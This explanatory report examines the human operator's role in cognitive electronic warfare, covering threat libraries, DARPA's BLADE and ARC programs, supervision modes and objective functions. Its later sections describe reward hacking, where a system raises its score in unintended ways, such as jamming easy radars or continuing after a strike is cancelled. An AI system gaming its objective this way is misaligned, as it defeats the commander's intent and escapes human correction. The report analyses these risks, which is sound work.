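# The human operator's role in cognitive electronic warfare

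## Jamming before machine learning, and the people who did it

Electronic warfare is the military use of radio, radar and other electromagnetic signals to attack, protect or observe. For most of its history, people prepared it in advance. Analysts studied an enemy's radar, engineers worked out how to interfere with it, and a crew used the result in flight. A cognitive electronic warfare system takes over much of this work during the mission. It assesses the signals around it, chooses responses toward a goal and learns from the results, faster than a person could. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has led two programs to build such systems, Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE) and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), and much about both is secret. Knowing how much control people had before makes it easier to judge how much these systems leave them.

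### What jamming does

A radar transmits radio energy and picks up the echo from an aircraft or ship. The delay of the echo gives the distance, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. A radio receives what another radio sends. Jamming means transmitting signals that stop a radar or radio from working, or that mislead it. According to *Cognitive RF Systems*, a lecture for radar engineers (Haigh, 2026), a radar jammer tries to confuse the returning echo, while a radio jammer overpowers the transmission.

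The US Defense Department divides electronic warfare into three branches, defined in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022). Electronic attack, which includes jamming, uses electromagnetic energy to degrade or deny the enemy's use of the spectrum. Electronic protection keeps the spectrum usable for one's own side, for instance with a radio that changes frequency to escape a jammer. Electronic support finds and catalogues friendly and hostile transmissions. Attack depends heavily on support, because jamming an emitter (any device that transmits, such as a radar or radio) requires identifying it.

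Even the warnings a crew receives depend on choices someone made on the ground before takeoff. The Australian defence magazine ADBR gives the example of a receiver that alerts the crew to every signal in L-band, a part of the spectrum that radars share with satellite navigation, radio and television. The alarm would sound almost constantly, so a programmer limits it to particular waveforms, such as the one a surveillance radar uses to track aircraft.

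### The library method

The receiver is paired with a threat library, which lists known emitters and the response prepared for each. Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) describe identifying radars as "a memory game" in *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND study for the US Air Force. A receiver scanned the known bands for bursts of power and measured each burst's average frequency, pulse duration and pulse repetition rate. Skilled operators at first compared these numbers with printed tables by hand. Computers later took over the comparison, and the tables became the mission data file, which maintainers load onto the aircraft.

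A new entry starts with a recording of the radar's signal. This is the least predictable step, because an aircraft or other sensor has to be in the right place when the radar transmits. If the radar is familiar, software matches the signal and updates the record with little human help. If not, an analyst compares the signal with everything known and tries to identify the radar. The analysis side also decides whether the evidence is good enough or sensors should collect more.

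Intelligence centres then turn the recordings into a description of the emitter. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), the doctrine for all US forces, assigns the definition of target parameters to national bodies such as the National Air and Space Intelligence Center. Their analysts identify the radar and determine which measurements distinguish it from others.

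Engineers then decide whether the finding calls for any change. After an F-35 fighter lands, its sensor data goes to reprogramming centres in the United States, where engineers judge whether a difference is significant enough for a new mission data file, as an Air Force officer explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*. If it is, they also choose the countermeasure, the jamming response to that emitter. The Army does this through one office of roughly 183 people. According to Fox (2024), in *Army Reprogramming Analysis Team*, its experts weigh the Army's priorities, reports from soldiers who use the equipment, and the limits of what the equipment can detect and counter before they write the software. A cognitive system would make this decision in flight, whereas under the library method a group of specialists makes it in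 an office, with time to debate it.

The engineers pass the new file to testers, who try it against a computer simulation of the emitter and decide whether the results justify release. Vedula and colleagues report that a solution quite often fails its first operational test and goes back for more work. Once it passes, the flying unit receives a generic notice, its staff help judge whether the update applies to their aircraft and region, and maintainers load it. The Air Force has worked to a quarterly schedule for the F-15 and B-52, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

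In flight, the system looks up a stored response to each threat it detects. In Aviation Today's 2018 article *Cognitive Electronic Warfare*, Raytheon engineer Dan Kilfoyle described the logic as "If you see this, then do that". The crew can respond to a warning by jamming or manoeuvring, or do neither, but they cannot get a new kind of response from the mission data file, which holds only the range of threats and responses its designers allowed for. People do control the response, but that control is divided among them. One person identified the radar, another chose the response, a third tested it, and the operator (the person responsible for the system during the mission) decides whether to use it, perhaps a year after the others have finished.

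### Fewer seats in the aircraft

The number of people doing this work inside the aircraft has fallen. The EA-6B Prowler, a jamming aircraft the US Navy first received in 1971 and sent to Vietnam the next year, carried a pilot and three electronic warfare officers, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *EA-6B Prowler*. One officer sat beside the pilot and also navigated, and the other two sat behind. The Prowler's successor, the EA-18G Growler, has two seats, so one officer does the electronic work that three used to share.

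The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, named a new receiver, better connectivity and linked displays as the main features intended to reduce the workload of the Growler's smaller crew. Aviation Today's *Teeth of the Growler* (2008) adds a communications jammer that combined four boxes of electronics into one, and a system to cancel interference, which had kept the Prowler's crew from talking by radio while jamming in the communications range. This equipment may not make up for having two fewer people. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Electronic Warfare Par Excellence* says only that some sources believe it does. The test office's early results from 2011 suggested that the Growler was effective in operation, but a test of the whole aircraft cannot show how much judgement was lost with the two officers.

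Single-seat fighters such as the F-35 have no electronic warfare officer. They are only loosely comparable to the Growler, which flies chiefly to jam, but their pilots must attend to hostile radars while also flying the aircraft and using its weapons, so they rely more on data prepared on the ground. Vedula and colleagues found that the newest fighters need orders of magnitude more of this data than older aircraft do. Many of the choices once made in the back seats of a Prowler are probably now made in advance and stored in files.

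### Why software-defined emitters defeat a library

A library of radar signatures works as long as the radars' signals stay the same, and for decades the hardware limited how much they could change. Britain's Chain Home, the first operational military radar, had its wiring fixed in 1938 to produce 25 pulses a second, each lasting 20 microseconds. Later radars could switch between waveforms, but at first that meant swapping circuit boards. Each radar type had a signature that lasted for years, so it was worth spending months studying it.

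A software-defined emitter generates its waveform from a program running on a reconfigurable chip, so the same hardware can transmit many different signals. Vedula and colleagues compare an older radar to a musical instrument with its own timbre, and a software-defined one to a synthesiser that can imitate the whole orchestra. A software-defined emitter can change its waveform within seconds, or even from one pulse to the next. It can also produce signals that nobody has recorded before, including random ones that look like noise. Some modern radar signals are hard to tell from commercial communications.

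The lookup finds no match for such an emitter, or the wrong one. Adding entries helps little, because the list of possible signals is endless and the radar may have abandoned a waveform long before analysts finish describing it. No chain of analysts, engineers and testers works fast enough to keep up with the most agile radars. Vedula and colleagues conclude that an aircraft facing them would need new information in real time, or within a few minutes at most.

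Specialised intelligence sensors can still recognise some software-defined radars by the faint traces their circuits leave in the signal. Engineers can sometimes build a filter from those traces, though this often takes months or years. The library is also still useful, because many older radars remain in service. John Thompson of Northrop Grumman, which makes electronic warfare equipment, told Aviation Today that the newer methods would add to existing systems, and that "we don't want to get rid of all the easy answers".

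### Agile, adaptive and cognitive systems

Engineers use three words for equipment that does more than give a fixed response, but marketers tend to use them loosely. Thompson distinguishes them by what the software can do beyond what its programmers wrote.

An agile system changes its behavior in an order set beforehand. For example, a transmitter that hops between frequencies in a fixed sequence is hard to follow, but it doesn't alter the sequence in response to what it senses.

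An adaptive system changes its response according to what it senses, within the limits of its program. Suppose a known radar has a slightly damaged antenna, so its signal falls just outside its library entry. A plain lookup misses it. Vedula and colleagues describe an adaptive receiver that works through a decision tree of foreseeable variations, accepts the partial match and adjusts the entry. Programmers anticipated that kind of damage, even if they never saw this case.

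A cognitive system also learns during use, so its behaviour at the end of a mission can differ from anything its makers loaded. In a hypothetical example from ADBR, a receiver records over several flights that when one type of radar illuminates the aircraft, a second type often follows, and the jammer and countermeasures launcher then activate. The first radar is for surveillance and the second guides missiles, but the receiver has not been given this information. From the pattern alone, it could come to classify the sequence as dangerous and start countermeasures without alerting the pilot. Because it learned partly from how the aircraft's defences reacted on earlier flights, it may have learned the wrong response if some of those reactions were unnecessary.

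The labels are unsettled. Vedula and colleagues say that learning during use marks a cognitive system, yet they list BLADE and ARC under adaptive systems. They also expect cognitive systems to need the library's data for training, so learning does not replace the library. Haigh includes human control in her definition, describing a cognitive system as one that predicts its environment, makes goal-directed decisions and learns from its own actions, all "with minimal human supervision".

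### One jamming decision, supervised three ways

"Minimal" can mean several things, and the usual terms describe three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under intent-level supervision, people set goals in advance, along with limits on what the system may transmit, where, when or against whom, and the system chooses the individual actions.

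A Growler escorting a group of strike aircraft might pick up a radar that matches nothing in its library and seems to be following the group. It may be a missile battery's radar in a new mode, or an air traffic control radar that serves both hostile military aircraft and airliners. Thompson raises the second case as a hard one for any machine.

With the officer in the loop, the display shows the signal, the system's best guess and a proposed countermeasure, and the jammer stays silent until the officer agrees. The officer may remember that there is a civil airport nearby and refuse. Waiting for approval takes time, during which a real missile radar would go on tracking. Even with the power to refuse, the officer depends on the system, because nobody can analyse an unfamiliar waveform in a few seconds. The officer therefore judges the system's description more than the signal itself.

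With the officer on the loop, jamming has already begun when the notice appears, though the officer can stop it. If the radar belongs to air traffic control, controllers may lose sight of airliners for as long as it takes the officer to notice, understand and react. If the officer is busy with something else, the jamming continues. Sue Robertson, an expert interviewed by ADBR, sees cognitive tools in electronic support as an aid to expert operators. In electronic attack, she thinks machines might replace people altogether because modern missiles are so fast and the workload is so heavy.

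Under intent-level supervision, people make their part of the decision on the ground, perhaps the day before. The commander sets the goal, called the mission intent, that no radar tracks the strike aircraft until they are clear. Planners add a constraint against transmitting on the frequencies that civil air traffic control uses near the airport. In flight, the system chooses a countermeasure or holds back, and the officer may learn of it only afterwards. The constraint protects airliners faster than any officer could if the planners foresaw a radar shared with civil air traffic control, but otherwise nobody gets the chance to object.

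The people who build this equipment disagreed in 2018 about the human's future role. Chris Rappa of BAE Systems told Aviation Today that humans had to come out of the cycle of observing, deciding and acting if systems were to outpace their adversaries. Thompson predicted that people would always sign off on electronic attack, "either in real time or by pre-arrangement", with pre-arrangement applying once the system's identification was sufficiently certain. The threat library is already a form of pre-arrangement. The engineer who wrote a library entry approved one response to one known radar, and testers tried it before anyone flew with it. A commander who sets a goal for a cognitive system also gives approval in advance, but for responses that do not yet exist to radars that nobody has identified.

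## What BLADE and ARC built, and what they said about operators

DARPA ran two related programs to build systems that could respond to unidentified emitters. BLADE, which began in 2010, dealt with radios, and ARC, which began in 2012, dealt with radars. DARPA and its contractors published program summaries, budget entries, contract notices and press releases, but little technical detail. They wrote far more about what the machines would do than about the people who would use them.

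### BLADE and enemy radios

DARPA invited bids for BLADE in July 2010. The system was meant to jam radios that adjust automatically to interference, including battlefield radios, command networks and the mobile phones that trigger improvised bombs. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology* (2010), DARPA wanted a jammer that learned to deal with a new radio in the field, instead of waiting for laboratory technicians to study it. Jammers would share information over a network and perform better as more joined. The four-year plan had three phases, covering the algorithms, a real-time system and a networked prototype. Only industry representatives with secret clearances could attend the classified briefings.

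BAE Systems won $8.4 million for the first phase in December 2010 and expected to finish by May 2012, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop electronic warfare machine learning* (2011). A team led by Lockheed Martin received $5.9 million for 15 months of similar work, GovConWire reported. By March 2014 DARPA considered Lockheed Martin the only company able to supply the software and planned to give it the third phase without a competition. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to field-test artificial intelligence to counter adaptive electronic warfare* (2014) gives the officials' reasoning.

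That award added $13.4 million and brought Lockheed Martin's contract to $29.4 million, according to *DARPA Awards BLADE Phase 3 Contract*, a notice from AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists. By those figures, the whole contract was worth $16.0 million before the third phase, which is less than the $17.8 million that AFCEA's *DARPA Awards Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare Contract* gives for one earlier extension.

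In the third phase, Lockheed Martin put its software into a Raytheon jammer and prepared to test it on the move, where signals bounce off the surroundings and both jammer and target change position. The work was due to end in October 2015. The company announced its flight test results in June 2016, and DARPA now lists the program as complete.

### ARC and enemy radars

ARC followed in July 2012 under the same program manager, Yiftach Eisenberg. It targeted ground and airborne radars that steer their beams electronically and can search for aircraft, track them and follow missiles. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar* (2012), DARPA also expected future radars to sense jamming attempts and adapt to defeat them. The agency called ARC a five-year effort, although its three phases added up to six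 years: 30 months for algorithms, 18 months for complete systems and two years for a real-time prototype.

The six organisations in the first phase were BAE Systems, the defence contractor Leidos, Vadum, Helios Remote Sensing Systems, Michigan Tech Research Institute, and Systems and Technology Research. Leidos won $12.9 million for phase 3 in December 2015, and BAE Systems won a phase 3 award in June 2016, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop advanced electronic warfare (EW)* (2016) reported.

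The same article lists BAE's first-phase contract at $36.7 million, which is probably a figure for the whole program. BAE Systems' *Revolutionary Electronic Warfare Technology to Detect and Counter Emerging Radar Threats* (2013) gives a value of $34.9 million for all three phases. Its *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016) gives a total of $35.5 million as of November 2016, including $13.3 million for phase 3.

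DARPA budgeted $20.5 million for ARC for fiscal year 2016, $19.5 million for 2017 and $4.2 million for 2018, according to its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017). It requested nothing for 2019. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) attributes the drop to "program completion and transition to Air Force, Marine Corps, and Navy".

ARC produced software, which BAE Systems presented in 2013 as an upgrade for a wide range of existing equipment. In 2016 the company named fifth-generation fighters as an example of where the technology might be used. America's fifth-generation fighters, the F-22 and F-35, have one seat, so a pilot working alone could get the change from stored responses to learned ones through a software update.

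### The loop

DARPA described nearly the same cycle for both programs. According to its ARC page, the system first isolates an unknown radar signal among hostile, friendly and neutral ones, then deduces what threat the radar poses. A radar searching a wide area, for example, is less urgent than one guiding a missile. The library method would look for a matching entry at this point, but ARC has to work from the signal's behaviour.

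Next the system creates and transmits a countermeasure "to achieve a desired effect on the threat radar". BLADE targeted communications. Paul Tilghman, a DARPA program manager who spoke for both programs, described its objective as stopping or otherwise denying the flow of information.

The system then judges whether the jamming worked. DARPA calls this battle damage assessment, but "effect assessment" is plainer, since jamming need not damage anything. The jammer cannot see the enemy's display, so it has to rely on changes in what the radar or radio transmits. If a radar that was tracking an aircraft goes back to searching, the jamming may have worked, or the crew may have changed modes for another reason.

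The result informs the next attempt. In her lecture, Haigh says that a cognitive electronic warfare system compares the effect it expected with the one it observed, updates its expectations and chooses the action with the best expected reward. This is reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trying actions and scoring the results.

The loop combines in one device the work that the library method divides among analysts, engineers and testers. Testers try a library response on a simulator before anyone flies with it, but a cognitive system first learns whether a new countermeasure works by transmitting it against the enemy. An operator who wants to prevent a bad countermeasure therefore has to act before the system has evidence of whether it works.

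DARPA wanted ARC to counter several radars at once, working either on a single aircraft or across several. It also wanted BLADE's jammers to share what they learned. The public descriptions do not specify who would be responsible for a response that several aircraft had developed together.

### What the tests showed

Before BLADE flew, Lockheed Martin had shown that the whole cycle could work against both known and unknown radios. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in 2014 that the company's equipment at that stage could handle only a limited number of signals and frequency bands.

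The flight tests used a modified Piper Navajo, a small propeller aircraft, carrying the software and Raytheon's Silencer jammer. In its press release, Lockheed Martin (2016) says its engineers and Raytheon representatives flew for several hours, collecting signals from military radios, mobile phones and specialised data links. More than 25 people from several government organisations watched as the system sensed, characterised and jammed radios that adapted to it.

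This is good evidence that the loop ran in the air against real transmissions, but it comes from the company that built the system, and the release gives no success or error rates. The test signals were instrumented, so engineers could probably measure the jamming's effect on the radios and compare it with the system's own assessment. That is the comparison a commander would most want before trusting the system, but neither Lockheed Martin nor DARPA published it.

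The release also mentions engineers aboard but no military operators. It does not describe anyone approving a countermeasure, overruling the system or setting its goals. The flights showed what the software could do, but not whether an officer with other duties could supervise it.

ARC's main public results come from the laboratory. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in 2016 that BAE Systems and its partners had run thousands of trials of real electronic warfare equipment against simulated radars by the end of phase 2. Engineers call this hardware-in-the-loop testing, where "in the loop" refers to the equipment, not a human operator. Louis Trebaol, who managed ARC at BAE Systems, said the company had characterised and countered advanced threats in this closed setting.

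DARPA reported in its 2017 budget document that engineers had installed all the major parts of the software on equipment supplied by the military services. They had also modeled radars they expected enemies to have in future, choosing ones that would challenge existing jammers. DARPA said the prototypes worked "effectively" in real time against unanticipated or ambiguous signals, but it did not define effectiveness or give a score. The phrase "thousands of tests" likewise doesn't show how many tests succeeded.

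Somebody also had to write the model of each simulated radar, so a signal could be new to the software without being new to the people who ran the test. A real enemy could build a radar that none of the models resembles. Chris Rappa of BAE Systems told Aviation Today in 2018 that no large store of data on unknown radars exists, and that the data engineers do have is sparse and often of poor quality.

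DARPA planned open-air tests of ARC for 2017 and 2018. BAE Systems had promised flight demonstrations by 2018, and Trebaol said the company would test against the most advanced radars in the American inventory. DARPA's last budget entry for ARC still lists the open-air tests as plans for the year. The program has ended and DARPA has published no results from them, probably for secrecy, since a list of radars that ARC could defeat would be useful to anyone who owned one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how well ARC worked outside a laboratory.

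### What the sources say about operators

DARPA's summaries hardly mention operators. The ARC page describes a system that will "automatically generate effective countermeasures", and *BLADE*, the equivalent page for radios, describes a shift away from "manual-intensive lab-based countermeasure development". Laboratory staff do that manual work, so DARPA was promising to eliminate months of analysis on the ground, not the officer in the aircraft.

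The clearest public wording about operators dates from the start of ARC. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in 2012 that the system would let human operators "command and receive feedback from the system" and had to "support autonomous and human-in-the-loop operation". The magazine repeated both of DARPA's requirements in 2016, as ARC entered its last phase.

These requirements don't establish what the contractors delivered. They also leave most questions about control open, since "command" could mean choosing each countermeasure, picking a target or only switching the system on. DARPA did not say publicly who would select the mode, whether a pilot could change it during a mission, or what the feedback would contain. The system also had to store new knowledge and countermeasures for people on the ground to analyse after the flight.

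There is less evidence for BLADE. Defense One's 2011 article *DARPA's 'smart jammer' to throw enemy off balance* describes algorithms that could quickly counter sudden changes in the signals around them or alert users to them. DARPA also wanted electronic warfare specialists to have the option of recording and analysing a transmission without jamming it. This choice matters because an enemy radio can be worth more as a source of intelligence than as a target. It depends on what the specialists are trying to achieve, so the software could not make it from the signal alone.

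Engadget's *DARPA awards BAE $8.4 million for BLADE wireless jamming initiative*, however, describes BLADE as working "without human involvement". That phrase is the journalist's. DARPA's word was "automatically", which can describe a system that a soldier switches on, points at a task and switches off.

Tilghman went further than DARPA's written summaries. In AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, an interview from about 2017 (judging by the tests he said were under way), he argued that electronic warfare could be fully autonomous "within the right constrained profile", partly because he thought mistakes in jamming did little harm. He did not say what the profile would contain or who would write it. He probably meant that people would set limits before the mission and the system would act freely within them, but he was describing what was possible, not how ARC was set up.

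Public sources show that DARPA required some form of command and feedback, that it required both modes in ARC, and that a senior official favoured autonomy within limits. No public account of BLADE or ARC describes a commander or operator giving the system a mission goal, or explains how the system would turn such a goal into choices. The common picture of operators setting the intent while the machine works out the details therefore goes beyond the public record.

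The picture is still a reasonable inference. DARPA's phrase "a desired effect" implies that somebody chooses the effect, and Tilghman's "constrained profile" implies that somebody sets the limits. Haigh's diagram of a cognitive system includes a human-machine interface and a store of mission knowledge alongside the software that plans and decides. But the diagram covers the whole field and would also fit software for hospital managers, so it doesn't establish what ARC's designers built.

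A simpler arrangement would also fit the evidence. Engineers could have fixed the desired effect in the software, such as making a radar lose track of the aircraft, and let the pilot choose only whether the system jammed automatically or asked first. The pilot would then command the system but not set its goal. As late as 2018, Dan Kilfoyle of Raytheon, the company whose jammer had carried BLADE, told Aviation Today that perhaps such systems would need a knob to turn the level of cognition up or down. He gave no sign that contractors had settled on a standard set of controls by then.

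### Minutes, real time or milliseconds

An operator can approve a response only if there is time to consider it, so which of these arrangements is workable depends on how fast the systems respond. Nothing public shows that BLADE or ARC responded in milliseconds, the speed writers often attribute to cognitive electronic warfare.

Lockheed Martin published the only figure for either program. According to its 2016 release, BLADE detected, characterised and countered advanced radios "in minutes, not months". DARPA gave no numbers. Its ARC page describes countermeasures "in real-time", the 2012 report on the solicitation has "near real-time", and the BLADE phase 3 notice refers to "tactically relevant" timeframes. Engineers use "real time" for a system that keeps up with whatever it is responding to, which could mean a fraction of a second for a missile radar and much longer for a radio network.

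DARPA's director at the time, Arati Prabhakar, also gave no figure for how long the process takes to succeed. She told a House subcommittee that "sensing, learning and adapting is going on continually", as Fighter Sweep's *DARPA* quotes her. According to Defense Daily, she said that developing an effective jamming signal for a new radar by the old method could take weeks or months. DARPA's budget documents put it at years, so the gain in speed depends heavily on the baseline.

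The millisecond figure comes from the slides for a 2026 lecture by Haigh. One slide compares teams of robots with cognitive radio-frequency systems, and lists "milliseconds or faster" as the speed at which the radio-frequency systems observe and decide. Another gives "seconds or faster" for functions such as electronic attack, and minutes to days for planning and management. Haigh was describing what this kind of system needs to do, and neither slide reports a measurement from BLADE or ARC.

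Her figures and Lockheed Martin's can both be right, because they probably measure different things. A single decision, such as which of several signals to transmit next, may take milliseconds. Finding a countermeasure that works against an unfamiliar radio may take many such decisions, with time after each to see how the radio reacts. Haigh also points out that a deep neural network cannot learn from one new example in flight. She proposes training most of the model before the mission and retraining only a small, fast part during use.

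An operator can't approve decisions that come every few milliseconds. Nor could an operator review the content of each one, because Haigh counts more than a thousand controllable settings in a single transceiver. An operator could probably do more during a search that lasts minutes. They could learn that an unfamiliar radio had appeared, read the system's estimate of what it was and stop the process before it finished.

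If the system learns by trying countermeasures, it transmits throughout those minutes, and its early attempts could disrupt an airliner's radio or a friendly network as easily as the final one. The useful time for human approval is therefore before the first transmission against a new emitter. ARC's human-in-the-loop mode may have required one approval at that point, covering everything that followed, or a separate approval for each attempt. Approving each attempt would have made learning very slow, and would hardly have suited an aircraft with a few minutes at most to respond. The published requirement is compatible with either.

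### What followed

Tilghman predicted in the AFCEA interview that the technology would be available in five to ten years, which would be roughly 2022 to 2027. DARPA planned to hand ARC to the services for use on particular aircraft, but it did not name the aircraft in its budget documents. No service appears to have announced that an aircraft carries ARC software.

The closest visible successor is the Navy's Reactive Electronic Attack Measures program, or REAM. Northrop Grumman has developed machine-learning algorithms under the program for the Growler to use in jamming agile, adaptive and unknown radars. In 2018, Aviation Today reported a target of around 2025 for getting REAM to the fleet. REAM has the same aim as ARC, and the Navy was one of ARC's intended recipients, but whether REAM uses any of ARC's software is not public.

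REAM's status is unclear. The target date has passed, and neither the Navy nor Northrop Grumman appears to have announced in 2025 or 2026 that REAM had reached the fleet, been delayed or ended. The Navy has asked for $497 million for the Next Generation Jammer in fiscal year 2027, up from $215 million the year before, according to GovConWire. That request covers the Growler's new jamming equipment as a whole and does not show whether software that learns in flight will control it. The question matters more for the Growler than for a fighter, because the Growler still carries an officer whose main job is electronic warfare and who could supervise the system properly.

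DARPA turned to the earlier part of the loop, recognising signals, with its Radio Frequency Machine Learning Systems program, which began in 2018 and which Tilghman managed. One aim was to identify a transmitter by small irregularities in its electronics, even when it imitates another. Defense Daily's *DARPA Taps BAE Systems To Develop AI* reported that BAE Systems received $9.2 million for three years of this work. The company later won up to $4.7 million to put machine learning into equipment that deciphers signals, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *BAE Systems Wins $4.7M from DARPA to Integrate Machine Learning*. Software that only analyses signals raises fewer problems of control, since its mistakes can mislead an operator but do not jam anyone.

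Researchers on another DARPA program, Squad X, concluded that systems could make smart decisions about detecting and attacking enemy signals without artificial intelligence, according to AFCEA's *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons*. They also found that artificial intelligence helped with planning but might not speed up soldiers' decisions. Tilghman had said that ARC and BLADE proved the opposite, because nobody can program a response to something unexpected. The programs may have dealt with signals of very different difficulty, so both conclusions could be right. Where ordinary software is enough, engineers can test every response in advance, and the operator knows what the system might do.

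In 2026 Haigh advised taking small steps. She separates better assessment of signals from better decisions about them, and suggests engineers ask which one a system needs. Under that approach, a Growler could use machine learning to work out what an unfamiliar radar is doing while the officer still chose how to respond, which is less than DARPA set out to build in 2012.

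## Mission intent: turning a commander's goal into a score to maximise

A system that picks its own countermeasures still needs a person to tell it what to achieve. Commanders already give people the intent of a mission and leave them to work out the actions. Software cannot use a goal in that form, so engineers first have to turn it into an objective function, a numerical score that the system tries to maximise.

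### An order and a score

The commander in the Growler example wants no radar to track the strike aircraft until they are clear. An electronic warfare officer given that order can ask whether it covers a coastguard radar far from the route. If there is no time to ask, the officer can make a sensible guess from knowing the plan and the commander. The officer also understands things that nobody said, such as the fact that the order lapses if the commander cancels the strike.

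The system maximises the objective function as written. If every radar that stops tracking adds the same amount to the score, jamming a coastguard radar scores as much as jamming one that guides missiles, and may be easier. If the function has no term for a cancelled strike, the system keeps jamming after the strike is cancelled. Engineers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score in a way that its designers did not want. The second edition (2025) of *Cognitive Electronic Warfare*, a textbook by Haigh and Julia Andrusenko, has a chapter on the objective function and a section on reward hacking.

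Subordinates also misread orders, but an officer can notice that an order no longer makes sense, and a commander can question an officer who seems to have misunderstood. Nothing in a badly written score makes the system stop, because the system is succeeding by that measure.

In a 2026 interview on From the Crows' Nest, a podcast of the Association of Old Crows, a society for electronic warfare professionals, Haigh explained that such a system needs objectives as well as a picture of the signals around it. Reinforcement learning calls these objectives the reward. The decision software picks the tools most likely to achieve them in the situation it predicts. Those tools may be ten stored waveforms or the means to build a new one during the mission. The more options the software has, the more its choice depends on the objective, which is its only basis for judging whether a waveform is useful.

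In a 2021 article for the magazine *Intersec*, Haigh and Andrusenko wrote that, from the standpoint of AI, electronic protection and electronic attack differ only in their objectives. Protection sets goals for one's own signals, and attack sets goals for the enemy's. The same decision software could therefore keep one radio network working or jam another, depending on the objective it is given.

### How the score works

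DARPA has not published an objective function for BLADE or ARC. Haigh describes systems that choose actions by expected reward, and a simple way to write this is as a weighted sum of effects:

choose the a in C that maximises E[ w₁X₁(a) + w₂X₂(a) + … + wₙXₙ(a) ]

Here a is an action, such as a way of dividing the jammer's power among several radars. C is the set of actions that the constraints allow, and the system searches only these. X₁(a) is the effect of the action on the first radar, which is 1 if the action disrupts the radar and 0 if it does not. The weight w₁ is how much that effect matters, and the other terms do the same for the remaining radars, up to radar n. E stands for the expected value, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Because each effect is 1 or 0, the expected effect on a radar is the probability of disrupting it.

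The weights express the commander's priorities, and the probabilities are predictions that the system revises as it learns. Haigh and Andrusenko describe a working example from the research company BBN, a system that protects radio communications from jamming. One part learns during the mission how well each protective strategy performs, and another uses those predictions to pick the best strategy for the moment. The system performed well even when it started with no training data. Learning improved its predictions, but the description doesn't mention the system changing what counts as good performance.

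Many of the predictions rest on little direct evidence. A chart in Haigh's lecture rates nine countermeasures in six environments. Some of the ratings were measured, and the software estimates the rest.

### Two radars and one weight

In an invented example, a jammer faces two radars, A and B. It can put all its power on one of them or split the power evenly. The table gives the probability of disrupting each radar and the score under three sets of weights. The weights add up to 1, so raising A's weight lowers B's.

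| Action | Disrupts A | Disrupts B | Score (A 0.50, B 0.50) | Score (A 0.62, B 0.38) | Score (A 0.63, B 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All power on A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.596 | 0.604 |
| Split evenly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| All power on B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.404 | 0.396 |

With equal weights, putting all power on A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, while splitting it scores 0.6, so the system splits. If A's weight is w, putting all power on A scores 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w. Splitting scores 0.6 whatever the weights, so the system puts all power on A once w exceeds 0.625 and, by the same arithmetic, all power on B once w falls below 0.375.

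The operator can steer this system without knowing anything about waveforms. After learning that A guides missiles, they can move all the jamming onto A by raising its weight to 0.7. Under the library method, the same operator could only use or ignore the stored response.

Changing the weights has very uneven effects, though. An operator could move A's weight from 0.4 to 0.6 and see no change, but moving it from 0.62 to 0.63 takes half the jammer's power away from B. That small step raises the best available score by only 0.004, but it cuts the chance of disrupting B from 0.6 to 0.1, so an aircraft flying past B goes from fair protection to almost none.

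The operator may never see the weight. A cockpit display might offer a button marked "A is the priority", with the weight behind it chosen by an engineer. Both 0.60 and 0.65 are reasonable translations of that label, but pressing the button would leave the power split between A and B at 0.60 and abandon B at 0.65.

The system's response can also change while the weights stay the same. Suppose A's weight is 0.6, and the system learns in flight that splitting the power disrupts each radar with probability 0.55 instead of 0.6. Putting all the power on A still scores 0.58, which is now the higher score, so the system abandons B without any change by the operator. Vedula and colleagues warn that copies of one system on different aircraft could learn differently and disagree about whether an emitter is a threat. However, they expect fighters in formation to exchange data, and any remaining differences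 to be small.

A weighted sum may also be the wrong kind of score. The commander wanted no radar to track the strike aircraft, which means disrupting both A and B. If the outcomes are independent, splitting the power has a 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 chance of doing that, while putting it all on one radar has a 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 chance. Yet with a weight of 0.7 on A, the sum favours putting all the power on A, because a gain against one radar makes up for a loss against the other. Engineers could instead give credit only when both radars are disrupted, but then the system would get no credit for disrupting one radar when it cannot disrupt both. The commander's sentence does not settle which score to use, and although an officer could ask, whoever writes the score has to decide.

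Operators could supply better weights if engineers asked them for judgments they can make. Langheim (2024), in *Operational Value of Information*, tackled the same problem for software that directs a fighter's sensors, and noted that experts find it hard to describe such a score explicitly. Langheim and the psychologist Benedikt Petermeier therefore asked pilots how accurate the data must be for each task, which tasks come first for each aircraft in view, and which of two sets of information they would prefer.

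A score built from the answers matched the experts' preferences in 93% of comparisons, and in every comparison where those preferences were fairly certain. This is encouraging, but the result may not carry over to jamming. Pilots know from experience what information they need, but they rarely find out whether a jamming pattern worked.

### Judging success from the enemy's behaviour

In the interview, Haigh gave a simple example of delegation by goal. A team of robots that has to rearrange a classroom needs no further orders or radio contact, because each robot can see what the others have done. The method is harder to apply to jamming because a jammer cannot directly see its effect on an enemy radar.

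The system has to rely on effect assessment, which DARPA based, for BLADE, on "over-the-air observable changes in the threat". It can detect whether the radar's transmissions changed in a way that usually accompanies disruption, but not whether its action disrupted the radar. Haigh and Andrusenko list this assessment among the measures that an electronic warfare system optimises, together with power use and the probability of detection, so the system maximises signs of success rather than confirmed success.

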